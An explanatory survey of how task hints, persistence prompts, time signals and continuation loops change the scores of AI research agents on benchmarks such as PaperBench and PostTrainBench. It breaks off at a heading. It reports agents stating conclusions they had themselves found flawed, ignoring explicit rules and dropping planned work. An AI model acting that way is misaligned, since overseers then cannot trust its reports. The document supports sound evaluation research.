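# Task Hints, Approach Suggestions and Time-Remaining Prompts in Evaluations of AI Research Agents

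## What an evaluation tells an agent besides the task

In an agent research evaluation, a language model works on a machine learning research task and an evaluator scores the result. The model, called an agent, uses tools and works through many steps, often for hours, without a person directing each step. The task may be to replicate a published paper, train a model that does better on some exam, or make existing code run faster. Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) offer *PaperBench* as a measure of model autonomy for the safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

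Besides describing the task, the evaluator tells the agent how to work, how long it has, when it may stop and sometimes which methods look promising. These additions can raise or lower the score, so two evaluations of the same model on the same task may produce different scores because of a few sentences in the prompt.

Benchmarks of this kind differ a good deal in the work they involve:

- PaperBench: agents rebuild, from scratch, the experiments of 20 papers from a leading machine learning conference of 2024.
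- MLE-bench: Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *MLE-bench*, enter agents in 75 past contests from Kaggle, a website for machine learning competitions, and compare them with the human leaderboards.
- RE-Bench: seven research engineering tasks in which, as the survey *Measuring Data Science Automation* (2025) describes them, the agent reduces either a model's loss (its prediction error) or a program's running time.
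- PostTrainBench: Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *PostTrainBench*, give agents ten hours and one GPU to train a small, raw language model to do well on a chosen test.
- OWE-Bench: Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026), in *OWE-Bench*, set 26 engineering tasks of 4 to 18 hours each, machine learning among them, and grade the work on cases the agent never sees.
- The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark: Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, ask agents to reproduce 19 successive improvements to the training of a small language model.

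### One run, from first message to grade

The scaffold is the program that passes messages to the model, runs its tool calls and determines when the run ends. It starts a run by sending the model a first message. In PostTrainBench, this message names the small model to be trained and the target test, describes the machine and lists the rules. The agent may not train on the test questions, edit the evaluation script or substitute another model, and it must finish within a set number of hours.

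The model replies with some text and, usually, a tool call, which is a request to run a command, write a file or search the web. The scaffold executes the request, appends the output to the conversation and sends the conversation back to the model. This loop may repeat a hundred times or more. A long run can produce more text than the model can take in at once, so the scaffold also has to shorten the history. The scaffold that Starace and colleagues built deletes old messages but keeps the instructions, so the evaluator's words remain in the conversation after the agent's early work has been deleted.

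Rank and colleagues include a condensed record of one run. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had ten hours to improve Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, at HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions. It made a to-do list, checked a timer, confirmed that the GPU was available and tested the untrained model on 20 problems, none of which the model solved. It then searched the web for training data and wrote a training script with a filter to keep HumanEval problems out of the data. The first training job, on about 203,000 examples, was 38% complete after nearly six hours when the command timed out.

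The agent checked the timer again, found just under four hours left, and cut the training data to 20,000 examples. That job finished, and after the agent replaced a missing configuration file, the model scored 28.7% on 150 problems. With 48 minutes left, the agent trained once more, on 30,000 examples, and the score was 37.3%. It then copied the model into the submission folder and ended the run at nine hours and twenty minutes.

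The evaluators then have a second AI agent inspect the code for signs of cheating. If it flags a run, that run receives the score of the untrained model. Otherwise the evaluators run the submitted model on the test and use the result as the grade.

No person intervened between the first message and the grade, so the evaluator had to put anything the agent should know in the opening message, in the files and tools on the machine, or in the scaffold's automatic messages. For example, Rank and colleagues supplied a timer and mentioned it in the prompt, and the agent checked it before both of its later training jobs.

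Evaluators also differ in what they let the agent learn about its grade. An agent in PostTrainBench can run the evaluation script at any time. PaperBench hides the grading rubric, so the agent must infer from the paper what the graders will look for. Cole and colleagues provide practice material on most tasks but withhold the final cases.

The two scaffolds also differ in what ends the run. PaperBench's basic scaffold continues until the model calls an "end task" tool or reaches the time limit. Zhao and colleagues instead use a search scaffold that has the model write modified versions of a training script, runs each version, picks the fastest (or, in some variants, a broken one worth repairing) and asks for further modifications, up to a fixed number of steps. The model cannot quit this search early, so an instruction not to quit would not affect when the run ends.

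### Why evaluators add instructions

Evaluators want to know what a model can do, and a task description alone is often not enough to show it. Trying to get a model's best performance is called elicitation. PaperBench illustrates why evaluators do this. In trials on a few of the papers, Starace and colleagues saw models describe a plan for the replication without calling any tools. Reasoning models, especially OpenAI's o1, tried to submit everything in one very long reply. Some models never read the whole paper, and many ended the task very quickly.

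A low score from such a run is hard to interpret. The model may be unable to replicate the paper, or it may have misunderstood what the evaluator wanted or stopped with hours left. Starace and colleagues therefore rewrote the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of the conversation) to address the failures they had seen. They told the agent that it must do the replication itself rather than explain how a person might, and warned it that the file reader shows only one page of a paper at a time. Even with these changes, they did not treat their scores as the upper limit of what the models could do.

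If an evaluator puts the main idea of a good solution in the prompt, a high score partly reflects that idea. Rank and colleagues supply no starter code, training data or strategy, because they want to learn whether an agent can find these for itself. Zhao and colleagues test agents with and without hints, and name the two tasks separately. In "record reproduction", the agent receives a description of an improvement and has to turn it into working code. In "record optimization", it gets no hint and has to think of the improvement as well. Using separate names seems right, although many sentences in real prompts fall somewhere between clarifying a task and solving part of it.

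### Four kinds of instruction

The speedrunning task makes a convenient example. It comes from a public contest to train a version of GPT-2, a small language model of 124 million parameters, to a fixed level of prediction error in the shortest time on eight GPUs. Between June 2024 and May 2025 the contestants brought the time down from 45 minutes to under 3. An agent receives a working training script and must make it faster. The evaluator could add any of these invented sentences:

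| Kind of instruction | Sample sentence |
|---|---|
| Approach suggestion | "Try replacing the current optimizer with Muon." |
| Persistence prompt | "Do not submit your first working script; keep looking for further speedups." |
| Time signal | "You have used three of your eight hours." |
| General advice on how to work | "Change one thing at a time and measure the training time after each change." |

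An optimizer is the rule that training uses to adjust a model's weights, and Muon is an optimizer that came out of this contest. The suggestion to use it is a task hint, meaning information specific to one task that helps the agent solve it. A rough check for a task hint is to paste the sentence into the prompt for an unrelated task, such as designing an aircraft. The suggestion to use Muon would be useless there, but the advice to change one thing at a time, the plea to keep going and the report of the time remaining would still make sense.

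A persistence prompt is a request to keep working that doesn't specify what the agent should do with the extra hours. It can be part of the first message, or the scaffold can send a similar request later, as a continuation message, when the agent tries to stop.

An evaluation can have two different time limits. The stated limit is the budget the evaluator tells the agent it has, and the enforced limit is when the scaffold ends the run. They are usually the same, but an evaluator can state four hours and enforce eight, or state no limit at all. The time signal may be a single figure at the start, a reminder during the run, or a timer that the agent has to remember to check.

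Real prompts mix these kinds of information. PaperBench's task instructions give the maximum number of hours and add that a good solution should need all of them, which combines a time signal with a persistence prompt. The continuation message in one of its scaffolds says that plenty of time remains, asks for only the next step and recommends starting with the most important parts of the paper. Rank and colleagues leave the method entirely to the agent but point out an option for testing on fewer questions while the work is in progress. This advice concerns a task-specific tool and doesn't reveal how to train the model. Comparing two whole prompts like these shows which one works better, but it is hard to tell which sentence made the difference.

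### Measuring what an instruction does

Raw results come in minutes, error rates or percentages of correct answers, and evaluators often rescale them so that different tasks fit on one scale. A normalized score sets the starting solution at 0 and a reference solution, or an estimated ceiling, at 1. If r is the agent's raw result, b the result of the starting solution and c the ceiling, then

normalized score = (r − b) / (c − b)

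Cole and colleagues use this formula and cut off anything below 0 or above 1. Zhao and colleagues arrive at the same quantity under the name "fraction of speedup recovered". They take the time saved by the agent and divide it by the time saved by the human record that came next:

fraction of speedup recovered = (starting time − agent's time) / (starting time − next record's time)

This is the general formula with the signs reversed in the numerator and denominator, because a lower time is better. It has no cut-off, so an agent that makes the script slower gets a negative score, and one that beats the human record scores above 1. This matters for instructions that hurt performance. If the scale stopped at 0, a useless submission and one worse than the starting point would get the same score.

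Some benchmarks use other scales. PaperBench reports the weighted share of rubric requirements that a submission meets. MLE-bench's headline figure is the share of contests in which the agent would have won at least a bronze medal, so an instruction that improves an entry without lifting it over the bronze threshold does not change that figure.

The effect of an instruction is the mean score with it minus the mean score without it, when the model, task, tools and enforced limit are held fixed. Published comparisons do not always meet these conditions. Starace and colleagues built a second scaffold that both rewords the prompt and removes the tool for ending the task, so the difference between their two scaffolds reflects both changes. Cole and colleagues come closer by varying the time budget they state to one model while keeping its task and tools the same.

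Suppose, with invented numbers, that the starting script trains the small language model in 10 minutes and the next human record took 8. The evaluator runs the agent four times with the plain prompt and gets scripts that take 10.0, 9.6, 9.8 and 9.4 minutes. Their normalized scores, the fraction of the 2-minute gap each script closes, are 0, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3, with a mean of 0.15. Four more runs, with one sentence about persistence added to the prompt, give 9.6, 9.0, 9.4 and 8.8 minutes, or scores of 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.6, with a mean of 0.40. The added sentence raises the mean score by 0.25, which is half a minute of training time.

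Eight runs are weak evidence that one sentence produced such a large gain. The best run without the sentence (0.3) beat the worst run with it (0.2), so an evaluator who ran each version once might have concluded that persistence does harm. The standard error of the difference is about 0.11, and with so few runs, a 95% interval extends from slightly below zero to slightly above 0.5.

The scatter in real evaluations can be wider than this. On one PaperBench paper, o1 made three attempts under identical instructions and scored 44.8%, 22.9% and 9.8%. Starace and colleagues recommend several runs for this reason, and they ran three per paper in their main experiment. Averaging over 20 papers makes the overall score much steadier, but an effect measured on a single task with a handful of runs could easily be noise.

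## Why agents stop before their time is up

Premature submission means ending a run with budget left when further work would have raised the score. Unused time alone is not enough to show this. An agent that solves a task in two of its eight hours has not submitted prematurely if it could not have improved the result in the other six.

To tell these cases apart, an evaluator needs to know how the run would have gone on. The most direct test is to save a copy of the submission when the agent tries to stop, make the agent continue until the enforced limit, and grade both versions. Over a number of runs,

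cost of stopping = mean score at the enforced limit − mean score at the first attempt to stop

A clearly positive difference means that the agent tends to stop too soon. If the difference is near zero, stopping early did not hurt the agent's results, however many hours it had left. The difference can also be negative, because an agent that keeps working may break something that worked.

This test measures what the same agent would have gained by continuing. A good human researcher could improve almost any submission in the remaining hours, so by that standard nearly every run would count as premature. Telling the agent to continue also changes the experiment slightly, because the agent learns that the evaluator wants more. PaperBench's second scaffold has no tool for ending the task, so its runs have no stopping point to compare with.

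Most of the published evidence is less direct. It consists of leftover time and money, agents' remarks about unfinished work, and judgments by people or other models based on the logs.

### Two research questions and six days

In 2026 a team at Princeton University, with collaborators who included staff of the UK AI Security Institute, gave agents the main questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not find the answers online or remember them from training. The papers' authors then reviewed the agents' papers as they would review a conference submission. The team calls this a shadow evaluation. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay by two of the researchers in AI as Normal Technology, reports that the reviewers rejected both of the agents' papers and that both agents left more than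 half of their API credit (the money for running the model) unspent.

One question was whether researchers can break a language model's personality into separate traits and control each one by altering the model's weights. The other was how to build an alarm that goes off when a model for tables of data is given new data on which it is less accurate. Neither question included hints about promising approaches.

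Both agents ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, with extra-high reasoning effort, in an open-source scaffold called OpenClaw. Each had $3,000 of API credit, a smaller budget for GPUs and a deadline of 120 hours, which the team later extended by 24. The agents could check the time and both budgets at any moment, and the logs show that they often did. AI as Normal Technology reports that the team also encouraged them to spend their budgets. The agents could also use a reviewing subagent, a separate instance of the model that saw only the finished paper and a NeurIPS review form.

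| | Personality traits | Accuracy alarm |
|---|---|---|
| API credit spent | $1,130 of $3,000 | $1,235 of $3,000 |
| GPU budget spent | $392 of $500 | $69 of $100 |
| Verdicts of the reviewing subagent | one Reject, three Weak Rejects | ten Weak Rejects |
| Grade from an original author (1 to 6) | 2, Reject | 1, Strong Reject |

Unspent credit is a poor measure of how early a run ended, because an agent that waits for a training job uses up hours but hardly any credit. The agent working on the accuracy alarm declared its work complete 3.5 hours before the original deadline, after using about 97% of its time. The team also describes an agent that declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its reviewer had rejected the paper again. This was probably the agent working on personality traits, because the alarm agent finished 3.5 hours before the original deadline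 and two hours before the extended one. Even seven hours is only about 6% of the original 120.

The agents cut their work much shorter in the exploration phase, when they were supposed to compare approaches. The personality agent planned to test three methods over 36 to 48 hours. It tried the first, saw some basic positive results, dropped the other two and ended its exploration after about five hours.

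The alarm agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within the first fourteen hours, based on small experiments. It then set out to write a paper arguing that no alarm of the requested kind was possible. It had more than 100 hours left but never looked for another approach. The original author who graded the paper objected that the failure of a few methods does not show that none would work.

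### The exploration gate and the extra day

The team had expected this problem because the agents had also settled on an approach too soon in two pilot runs, which used the same questions but had the model's reasoning switched off. The team therefore added a gate to the scaffold that, for the first 48 hours, kept the agent from starting to write its paper unless a subagent rated the exploration as sufficient.

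In the personality run, the subagent approved the agent's first request, so the gate held the agent back for only a few hours. In the alarm run, the subagent refused twice, which extended the exploration phase into the second day. But by then the agent had already rejected its last approach, and it did not come up with a new one in the extra hours. AI as Normal Technology counts time spent on exploration among the explicit rules that the agents ignored. That seems a little harsh for the gate, since the team had provided a way around it. A gate without an override might have kept the personality agent on its other two methods, but the team did not try one.

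Near the original deadline, both agents handed in drafts with completion reports. The reports included the reviewing subagent's verdict, Weak Reject, and listed what the agents would do with more time. The team wanted to see the best work the agents could do, so it gave them another day.

The personality agent used the extra time to test a new method on three GPUs for nine hours. The method failed decisively, and the agent recorded the negative result and finished. The alarm agent revised its paper and submitted it with two hours left, but the paper still received a Weak Reject. If the personality agent was the one that had stopped with seven hours left, it did not have enough time then for the nine-hour experiment. Stopping may therefore have been reasonable, although the agent could have run the experiment days earlier.

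The extension resembles the continuation test, but the original authors graded only the final papers, after the extra day and a rewrite for readability that the team had requested. No expert graded the drafts from when the agents first stopped, and an AI reviewer using a coarse scale could miss a modest improvement.

The team believes that more time would have produced longer papers with the same central weaknesses. The reviewers' main complaints support this view, since they concerned the choice of data and experiments and the agents' conclusions more than the amount of work. If the team is right, neither agent submitted prematurely in the strict sense, because a few more hours would not have brought their work up to the evaluators' standard, which it fell well below. Ending exploration early probably did more harm than submitting early, although nobody reran either project with the full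 exploration phase to find out.

The team then repeated the accuracy-alarm project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. This time, if the agent stopped with time and money left, a loop around it had another instance of GPT-5.6 Sol review the paper, then restarted the agent with the review.

GPT-5.6 Sol spent the full $3,000 in just over two days and left nearly 100 hours unused. It spent most of the money testing one hypothesis after another, began larger experiments late, and had only a few hundred dollars left for writing. It found a dataset with real changes in conditions over time or place, whereas the Claude agent had relied almost entirely on artificial changes. But the team saw no original contribution in the paper, and many of the experiments were too small to support a conclusion.

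The loop prevented GPT-5.6 Sol from finishing early, so the repeat can't show whether the model would have stopped by itself. The repeat does show that an agent can use up its budget and still do poor research. GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, did stop early on a different task, and the maintainers of the PostTrainBench leaderboard note that they had to prompt it to continue each time.

The experiment consisted of five runs on two questions. The pilot agents returned papers within a few days, while the main agents worked almost to the deadline. Between the two sets of runs, the team turned reasoning on, added the gate and revised the scaffold, and any of these changes may explain the longer runs. The reviewers had also answered the same questions themselves and knew that an AI had written the papers, which could have made them more severe. These limitations cast little doubt on the record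 of what the agents spent and when they stopped, but five runs are too few to estimate how often agents stop early.

### Early stopping across 100 research tasks

In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied a much larger set of runs. They built 100 tasks from published papers in seven scientific fields. In each task, the agent learns what earlier work established and what problem remains, and must carry out a study and write a report. Each of eight combinations of model and scaffold attempted every task once, for 800 runs in all. A run ended when the agent committed its final report or used up its budget.

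Human experts read a sample of the runs and listed 45 kinds of failure, including stopping early. An AI judge with access to the code, logs, data and reports then inspected all 800 runs and marked each kind of failure it found. It marked 12,712 in total, or about 16 per run.

Stopping early accounts for few of these failures. Fei and colleagues place it in a group that they attribute to shallow reasoning and an inability to adapt, which makes up 27.6% of the total. Within this group, three failures to change the plan (stopping early, polishing a local improvement and clinging to a failed approach) together make up 11%, or roughly 390 marks. A run can receive each mark only once, so the judge found early stopping in at most about half of the runs, and probably in far fewer. The choice of system also seems to matter, since Fei and colleagues report that the group as a whole varies more between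 systems than unsupported claims or methodological shortcuts do.

The most common failure was finding a serious flaw and reporting the conclusion anyway, which the judge marked in 82.5% of the runs. In one run, the agent had to test whether a simple model could forecast the energy demand of heating and cooling systems as well as a neural network. It reported that the simple model was better by 22.4%. But the network had learned so little that its forecasts were hardly more accurate than predicting the average every time. The agent called the result "uninterpretable" in its own review section but left the claim at the top of the abstract. Retraining the network, or adding a basic comparison that the review had asked for, would have taken about one line of code.

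This is about the strongest evidence of premature submission that a log can provide without a continuation test. The agent had identified the next piece of work, which was small. An agent that works for longer may still use its time poorly. On a task that averaged scores over six physics problems, another agent raised its mean from −10.04 to −2.03 in four attempts. Most of the remaining shortfall came from one problem, which scored −12.1, and the agent had correctly identified it as the one that mattered. After one unsuccessful attempt at it, the agent returned to a problem where it had already beaten the published result and raised that score from 0.38 to 0.79.

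This raised the mean by 0.07. Closing half the shortfall on the worst problem would have raised it by about 1.0. The agent's sixth and seventh attempts added nothing, so someone looking only at the scores might have thought there was little left to gain. A score that has stopped rising is therefore weak evidence that the agent was right to stop.

There are two reasons to be careful with the count of early stops. First, the label records a judge's opinion that the agent should have continued, and nobody resumed the runs to check. The judge agreed well with human experts overall in a sample of 50 runs (a kappa of 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement), but Fei and colleagues are less confident in the group of failures that includes early stopping. Second, they did not compare early stops with the budget remaining at the time. Some agents may have stopped because they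 were short of time or tokens, which was perhaps sensible.

### Possible causes

If agents stopped because they believed the work was finished, they should express satisfaction with it in their closing reports. But both Princeton agents gave their papers a Weak Reject and listed further steps. Agents in the larger study often wrote down a serious flaw and then ignored it, which is also evidence against a simple mistake about quality. Some evidence points the other way. An outside reviewing tool had recommended accepting early drafts of both Princeton papers, and both agents gave that verdict too much weight in their final reports. The Princeton agents were also instructed to review their own work, and an agent that never does so could easily mistake its submission for a finished one.

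A related explanation is that research has no pass mark, but this cannot be the whole explanation. Researchers have no equivalent of a programmer's tests to show when a paper is good enough. For 70 of their 100 tasks, Fei and colleagues gave the agent no score or target by which to measure progress. The Princeton agents, however, did have a standard. They knew that the evaluators would use a NeurIPS review form, and their reviewing subagent applied it. They stopped after the subagent had rejected every draft.

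It may matter more whether failing the standard has any consequence. Fei and colleagues suggest that a scaffold could refuse a report in which the agent calls its own result uninterpretable, until the agent changes either the result or the claim. They did not test this. They also do not compare early stopping on tasks with and without a measurable target, because the two sets differ in subject and kind of discovery. Running the same task with the score visible and then hidden would be a better test.

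The Princeton team favors the explanation that agents expect work to take as long as it takes people. Language models learn from human writing, in which revising a paper takes days, but an agent can reread and edit one hundreds of times in a few hours. An agent with human expectations might therefore conclude that the last 3.5 hours are too short to be useful. The personality agent's behavior fits this explanation, since it planned 36 to 48 hours of exploration and finished in five. But it may instead have simply abandoned its plan, which is how the team interprets the episode elsewhere.

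The evidence for this explanation is indirect. To test it, an evaluator could ask agents to estimate how long each piece of work will take, compare the estimates with the actual times, and check whether the agents that overestimate most also stop earliest. The logs show that both agents kept checking how much time they had, which rules out the simpler explanation that they didn't know.

Long runs also overfill the context window (the limit on how much text the model can process at once), and when the scaffold condenses the history, an instruction to keep exploring may be lost or weakened. The Princeton team saw agents acknowledge rules early on and break them later, and attributes this to that process. A software fault forced the scaffold to restart the agent's session 14 times in the alarm run and five times in the personality run, and the agent lost some of its accumulated context each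 time. The two runs still failed in much the same way. This is only slight evidence that lost context was not the main cause, because it compares just two runs, which addressed different questions.

Training may also teach agents to stop early. Developers reward models for completing tasks, and if an acceptable result earns the full reward, an agent may learn to stop as soon as it has something to submit. Neither study tests this explanation. Doing so would require comparing versions of one model that differ only in how training rewarded them.

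Fei and colleagues argue that the failures come from the models, not the scaffolds, because the same failures appear in all eight combinations of model and scaffold. But six of the eight used the same scaffold, Anthropic's Claude Code, and no model ran in more than one scaffold, so the comparison cannot clearly separate the effects of model and scaffold. Even if the models are responsible, they might have learned the habit of stopping early from human text as easily as from rewards.

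## Prompts and loops that keep an agent working

An evaluator can keep an agent working without knowing why it stops. The mildest way is to ask for persistence in the first message. A stronger way is to set a minimum working time and have the scaffold reject any earlier submission. The scaffold can also answer every stop with a message to continue, or the evaluator can remove the submission tool, so that the run ends only when time runs out. A person can also watch the run and tell the agent to continue each time it stops.

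### Where each measure acts

Most of these measures are small changes to the scaffold's main loop. In simplified form, with all of them marked:

```
messages = [instructions, task]          # PERSISTENCE PROMPT: a sentence here
while time_used < enforced_limit:
    reply = model(messages)
    add reply to messages

    if reply calls the submit tool:      # NO SUBMIT TOOL: delete this branch
        if time_used < minimum_time:     # MINIMUM WORKING TIME
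            add "Too early to submit." to messages
        else:
            end the run
    else if reply calls another tool:
        add the tool's output to messages
    else:                                # the agent stopped without submitting
        add "Please continue." to messages    # CONTINUATION MESSAGE
```

Some scaffolds don't automatically prompt the agent to continue, so a reply without a tool call ends the run unless a person prompts the agent by hand.

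An agent can ignore what its prompt says about how long to work. Starace and colleagues told agents that a good solution should need all the available hours, yet most of the models they tested frequently finished early. The prompt may still have made them work a little longer, but testing that would require runs without the sentence.

A sentence in the prompt presumably works better when the agent stops because of a factual mistake. Claude Code can run a training job in the background, and the model sometimes expects the job to finish after it has sent its last message. In PostTrainBench that message ends the session, so the job does not finish. Rank and colleagues therefore add a line, for Claude Code only, telling the agent to make sure every process has finished before it writes its last message. The line prevents one kind of early exit but includes no instruction about how hard to work.

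A minimum working time makes the agent keep working, but the agent can still use the time badly. The Princeton team's exploration gate set such a minimum for one phase of the work, and a reviewer could lift it. A continuation message, unlike a minimum time, can give the agent information. It may be a fixed phrase or contain a review of the work so far, as in the Princeton team's repeat with GPT-5.6 Sol.

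Without a submit tool, a run ends only at the enforced limit. But the model can still respond as if its work were finished, with plain text and no tool call, and the scaffold then has to reply with a continuation message. This message matters more when there is no submit tool, because the agent may receive it many times.

### PaperBench's two scaffolds

The best-known comparison comes from PaperBench, which OpenAI released in April 2025. Starace and colleagues first ran six models in a scaffold called BasicAgent, with a 12-hour limit. They found from the logs that every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet often finished early, claiming either that the replication was complete or that they had hit a problem they could not solve.

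The team then built IterativeAgent, which removes the agent's ability to end the run and uses prompts that encourage it to work piece by piece. They tried three of the models in it. The scores are percentages of the weighted rubric, with one standard error:

| Model | BasicAgent | IterativeAgent | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 13.2 ± 0.3 | 24.4 ± 0.7 | +11.2 |
| o3-mini | 2.6 ± 0.2 | 8.5 ± 0.8 | +5.9 |
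| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.0 ± 0.8 | 16.1 ± 0.1 | −4.9 |

DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash ran only in BasicAgent and scored 6.0%, 4.1% and 3.2%.

Which model came first depended on the scaffold. Claude 3.5 Sonnet led o1 by almost eight points with BasicAgent but trailed it by more than eight with IterativeAgent.

The gain for o1 looks solid because its mean score rose on all 20 papers, though on one of them by only 0.2 points. The gain for o3-mini is less even. More than a third of its overall gain came from one paper, on a method for statistical inference by simulation, where its score rose from 2.0% to 45.5%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did worse on 14 papers and better on six.

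Most of o1's gain came from writing more of the required code. The rubric has separate requirements for writing the right code, running it successfully and obtaining results that match the paper. o1's score on the code requirements rose from 19.5% to 43.3%. Its execution score slipped from 5.7% to 4.5%, a difference within the noise, and it scored zero on matching results in both scaffolds.

### Why the two changes cannot be separated

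To tell the effect of the missing exit from that of the new prompts, a full test would need four versions:

| | Original prompts | Piece-by-piece prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Agent can end the run | BasicAgent | no runs |
| Agent cannot end the run | no runs | IterativeAgent |

With only two of the four cells, the comparison yields a single sum:

change in score = effect of removing the exit + effect of the new prompts + interaction

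The interaction is any effect the two changes have together beyond the sum of their separate effects. For o1, the two separate effects and the interaction add up to 11.2 points, but the data don't show how that total divides among them. Each change addressed a problem seen in o1. The model often quit early, which removing the exit prevents, and in early trials it had tried to submit everything in one long reply, which the new prompts discourage.

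For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the new prompts are the more likely cause of the lower score, because it seldom finished early in BasicAgent, so removing the exit could change little. Starace and colleagues similarly think the prompts suit OpenAI's reasoning models in particular. They suspect that Claude 3.5 Sonnet could beat o1's IterativeAgent score if it ran in a BasicAgent without an exit, which would take a gain of about 3.5 points.

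The missing version would have been easy to build. According to a UK government reimplementation of Starace and colleagues' benchmark, IterativeAgent is mostly the basic scaffold without the submit tool and with a different continuation prompt. An evaluator could have removed the tool and kept the old prompt, perhaps with a small edit to any mention of submitting.

PaperBench is therefore good evidence that a scaffold designed to keep an agent working can nearly double its score. It is weaker evidence that persistence itself raises scores, and no evidence that one set of persistence instructions will suit every model.

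### What the extra hours are worth

Starace and colleagues also ran o1 in IterativeAgent for 36 hours. It scored 26.0%, only 1.6 points more than in 12 hours. On four papers, they graded snapshots of the work saved during the run and found that o1 had reached most of its score after the first hour.

If o1 earned most of its points within an hour, keeping it at work for the other eleven hours cannot explain much of the 11-point gain. Removing the exit would matter mainly in runs that had ended within minutes, and the rest of the gain would be due to the prompts.

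Newer models make better use of a long run. ByteDance's Seed group, in *EdgeBench* (2026), tracked five models over 12 hours on 134 tasks and fitted a curve to each model's average performance:

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

Here t is the elapsed time in hours, S_max is the ceiling the curve approaches, t_mid is the time at which performance reaches half of that ceiling, and β sets how sharply the curve rises. For Claude Opus 4.8 the fitted values are 0.55, 0.8 hours and 0.93. For GPT-5.5 they are 0.60, 0.9 hours and 0.53. Putting these into the formula gives:

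| Elapsed time | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 39% | 36% |
| 6 hours | 48% | 44% |
| 12 hours | 51% | 48% |

An agent that followed the average curve would miss out on about 12 points if it stopped after two hours, and three or four if it stopped after six. So continuing helps most when an agent would otherwise quit very early, and the benefit shrinks quickly after that.

These figures are averages over tasks and describe how performance grew in *EdgeBench*'s own setting. An agent that has declared itself finished may gain less from the same hours, because it may have run out of things it considers worth trying.

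### Continuing by hand in PostTrainBench

Rank and colleagues found that most agents in PostTrainBench ended their runs well before the ten-hour limit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Codex typically finished within two or three hours, and even GPT-5.2, one of the best performers, left time unused. Some runs with Qwen3 Max, an Alibaba model, ended after 30 minutes to three hours without producing a valid model.

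Rank and colleagues also noticed that, within each scaffold, agents that ran longer tended to score higher, and suggested that encouraging agents to use the full time might raise scores. The correlation is weak evidence for this because it compares different models, and a more capable model may both work longer and score higher. When they varied the reasoning effort of a single model, GPT-5.1 Codex Max, the high setting ran for about five and a half hours and scored 17.2%, while the medium setting ran for about four hours and scored 19.7%. They attribute the lower score at high effort to the extra text, which forced the scaffold to condense the history more often.

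In April 2026, Rank and colleagues added entries labeled "Reprompted" to their public leaderboard. For these, a person prompted the agent to continue each time it stopped before the time budget expired. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, both run in Codex, each appear twice, once with reprompting and once without.

Comparing an agent with and without reprompting isolates the effect of continuation better than comparing PaperBench's two scaffolds, because the first message and the tools can stay the same. The comparison still needs enough runs to distinguish a real gain from chance. GPT-5.4's score without reprompting had a standard deviation of 2.4 points across three runs. If the reprompted score varied as much across three runs, the difference between the two averages would have a standard error of about two points, so a gain of two or three points could easily be chance.

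The harder problem is comparing a reprompted model with one that worked alone. Epoch AI, a research group that republishes Rank and colleagues' scores, says the benchmark permits no human interaction, and Rank and colleagues' prompt tells the agent to expect none. A person who types "continue" contributes no ideas about training, but the message tells the agent that time remains and that the evaluator wants more. The person also decides that the agent should keep working, a decision other agents have to make for themselves.

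Whether this is unfair depends on what the score should measure. If it should measure what a model can achieve when made to use its time, the reprompted entry is the better one, and every other model that stops early should be reprompted too. If it should measure how well a model does research unattended, the plain entry is the right one, because deciding when to stop is part of the job. Ranking a reprompted GPT-5.5 against a Claude model that quit after four hours doesn't measure either of these.

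The confusion can spread as other people reuse the results. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports PostTrainBench scores for one of the small models, Qwen3-4B, of 27.5% for GPT-5.5 in Codex and 18.6% for GPT-5.4 in Codex, and labels the rows only with the scaffold and the model. If someone had prompted only one of the agents to continue, part of the nine-point gap would come from that, but a reader would naturally take the gap as progress between models. In the same table, GPT-5.4 reaches 25.6% in a different agent system, AutoTrainess, so changes outside the model can account for most of a gap this size.

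An automatic rule would be fairer than prompting selected models by hand, and it would remove variation in wording and timing. The scaffold could send the same short message to any agent that stops before the time limit, and the evaluator could report both the score at the first stop and the score at the end.

### Loops with no finishing line

Some research loops repeat without checking whether the agent thinks it has finished. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy popularized one of these, known as autoresearch or the "Karpathy loop". The agent changes a program, measures the result, keeps the change if the result improves and discards it otherwise, then starts again. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) describes how Karpathy gave agents a single-GPU training script of about 630 lines, which they improved over hundreds of experiments without human supervision.

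The paper applies the same pattern to aligning text with recordings of Quran recitation. The agents started from a stub that returned no answers. Their best program did roughly ten times better on held-out data than a pipeline engineers had refined by hand for months, and it replaced that pipeline in a working application.

So agents can make real gains during a long unattended run, at least where a script can score each attempt quickly. The result is weaker evidence that writing "never stop" in the prompt helps, because the loop also gives the agent a next step after every experiment, and that may be the main reason it keeps working. Running the same loop with and without the instruction and counting how often the agent quits would test this.

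*Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026) comes closer to such a comparison. Its agent proposes mechanisms that might improve on a baseline, then writes a report. With the basic prompt, the agent tended to settle on the first mechanism that looked defensible and write its report after one shallow pass. A reworded prompt led it to combine several mechanisms earlier, but it still stopped after one pass, and the best set of candidates did not change.

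An external loop extended the search in two logged runs. In one, the agent tried to stop at a candidate whose score differed from the baseline by no more than noise, but the loop blocked the stop and required more work. The other run also continued past the point where the agent would have ended it. One of the two still kept the baseline as its final answer.

That last outcome is a good sign, because a system that pushes an agent until it reports success would be dangerous in research. But two logged runs cannot show that the longer search found better mechanisms. In another run, a strong prompt without the loop also led to a real mechanism, although that mechanism made the results worse for boreal (far northern) regions. The evidence suggests that the loop keeps agents working longer, but there is still little evidence on whether it improves the quality of their work.

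The loop's rule is also more selective than a minimum working time. It discourages stopping when the agent's search has produced little, whereas a minimum time applies equally whether the agent has finished its solution or abandoned it.

### What goes wrong in longer runs

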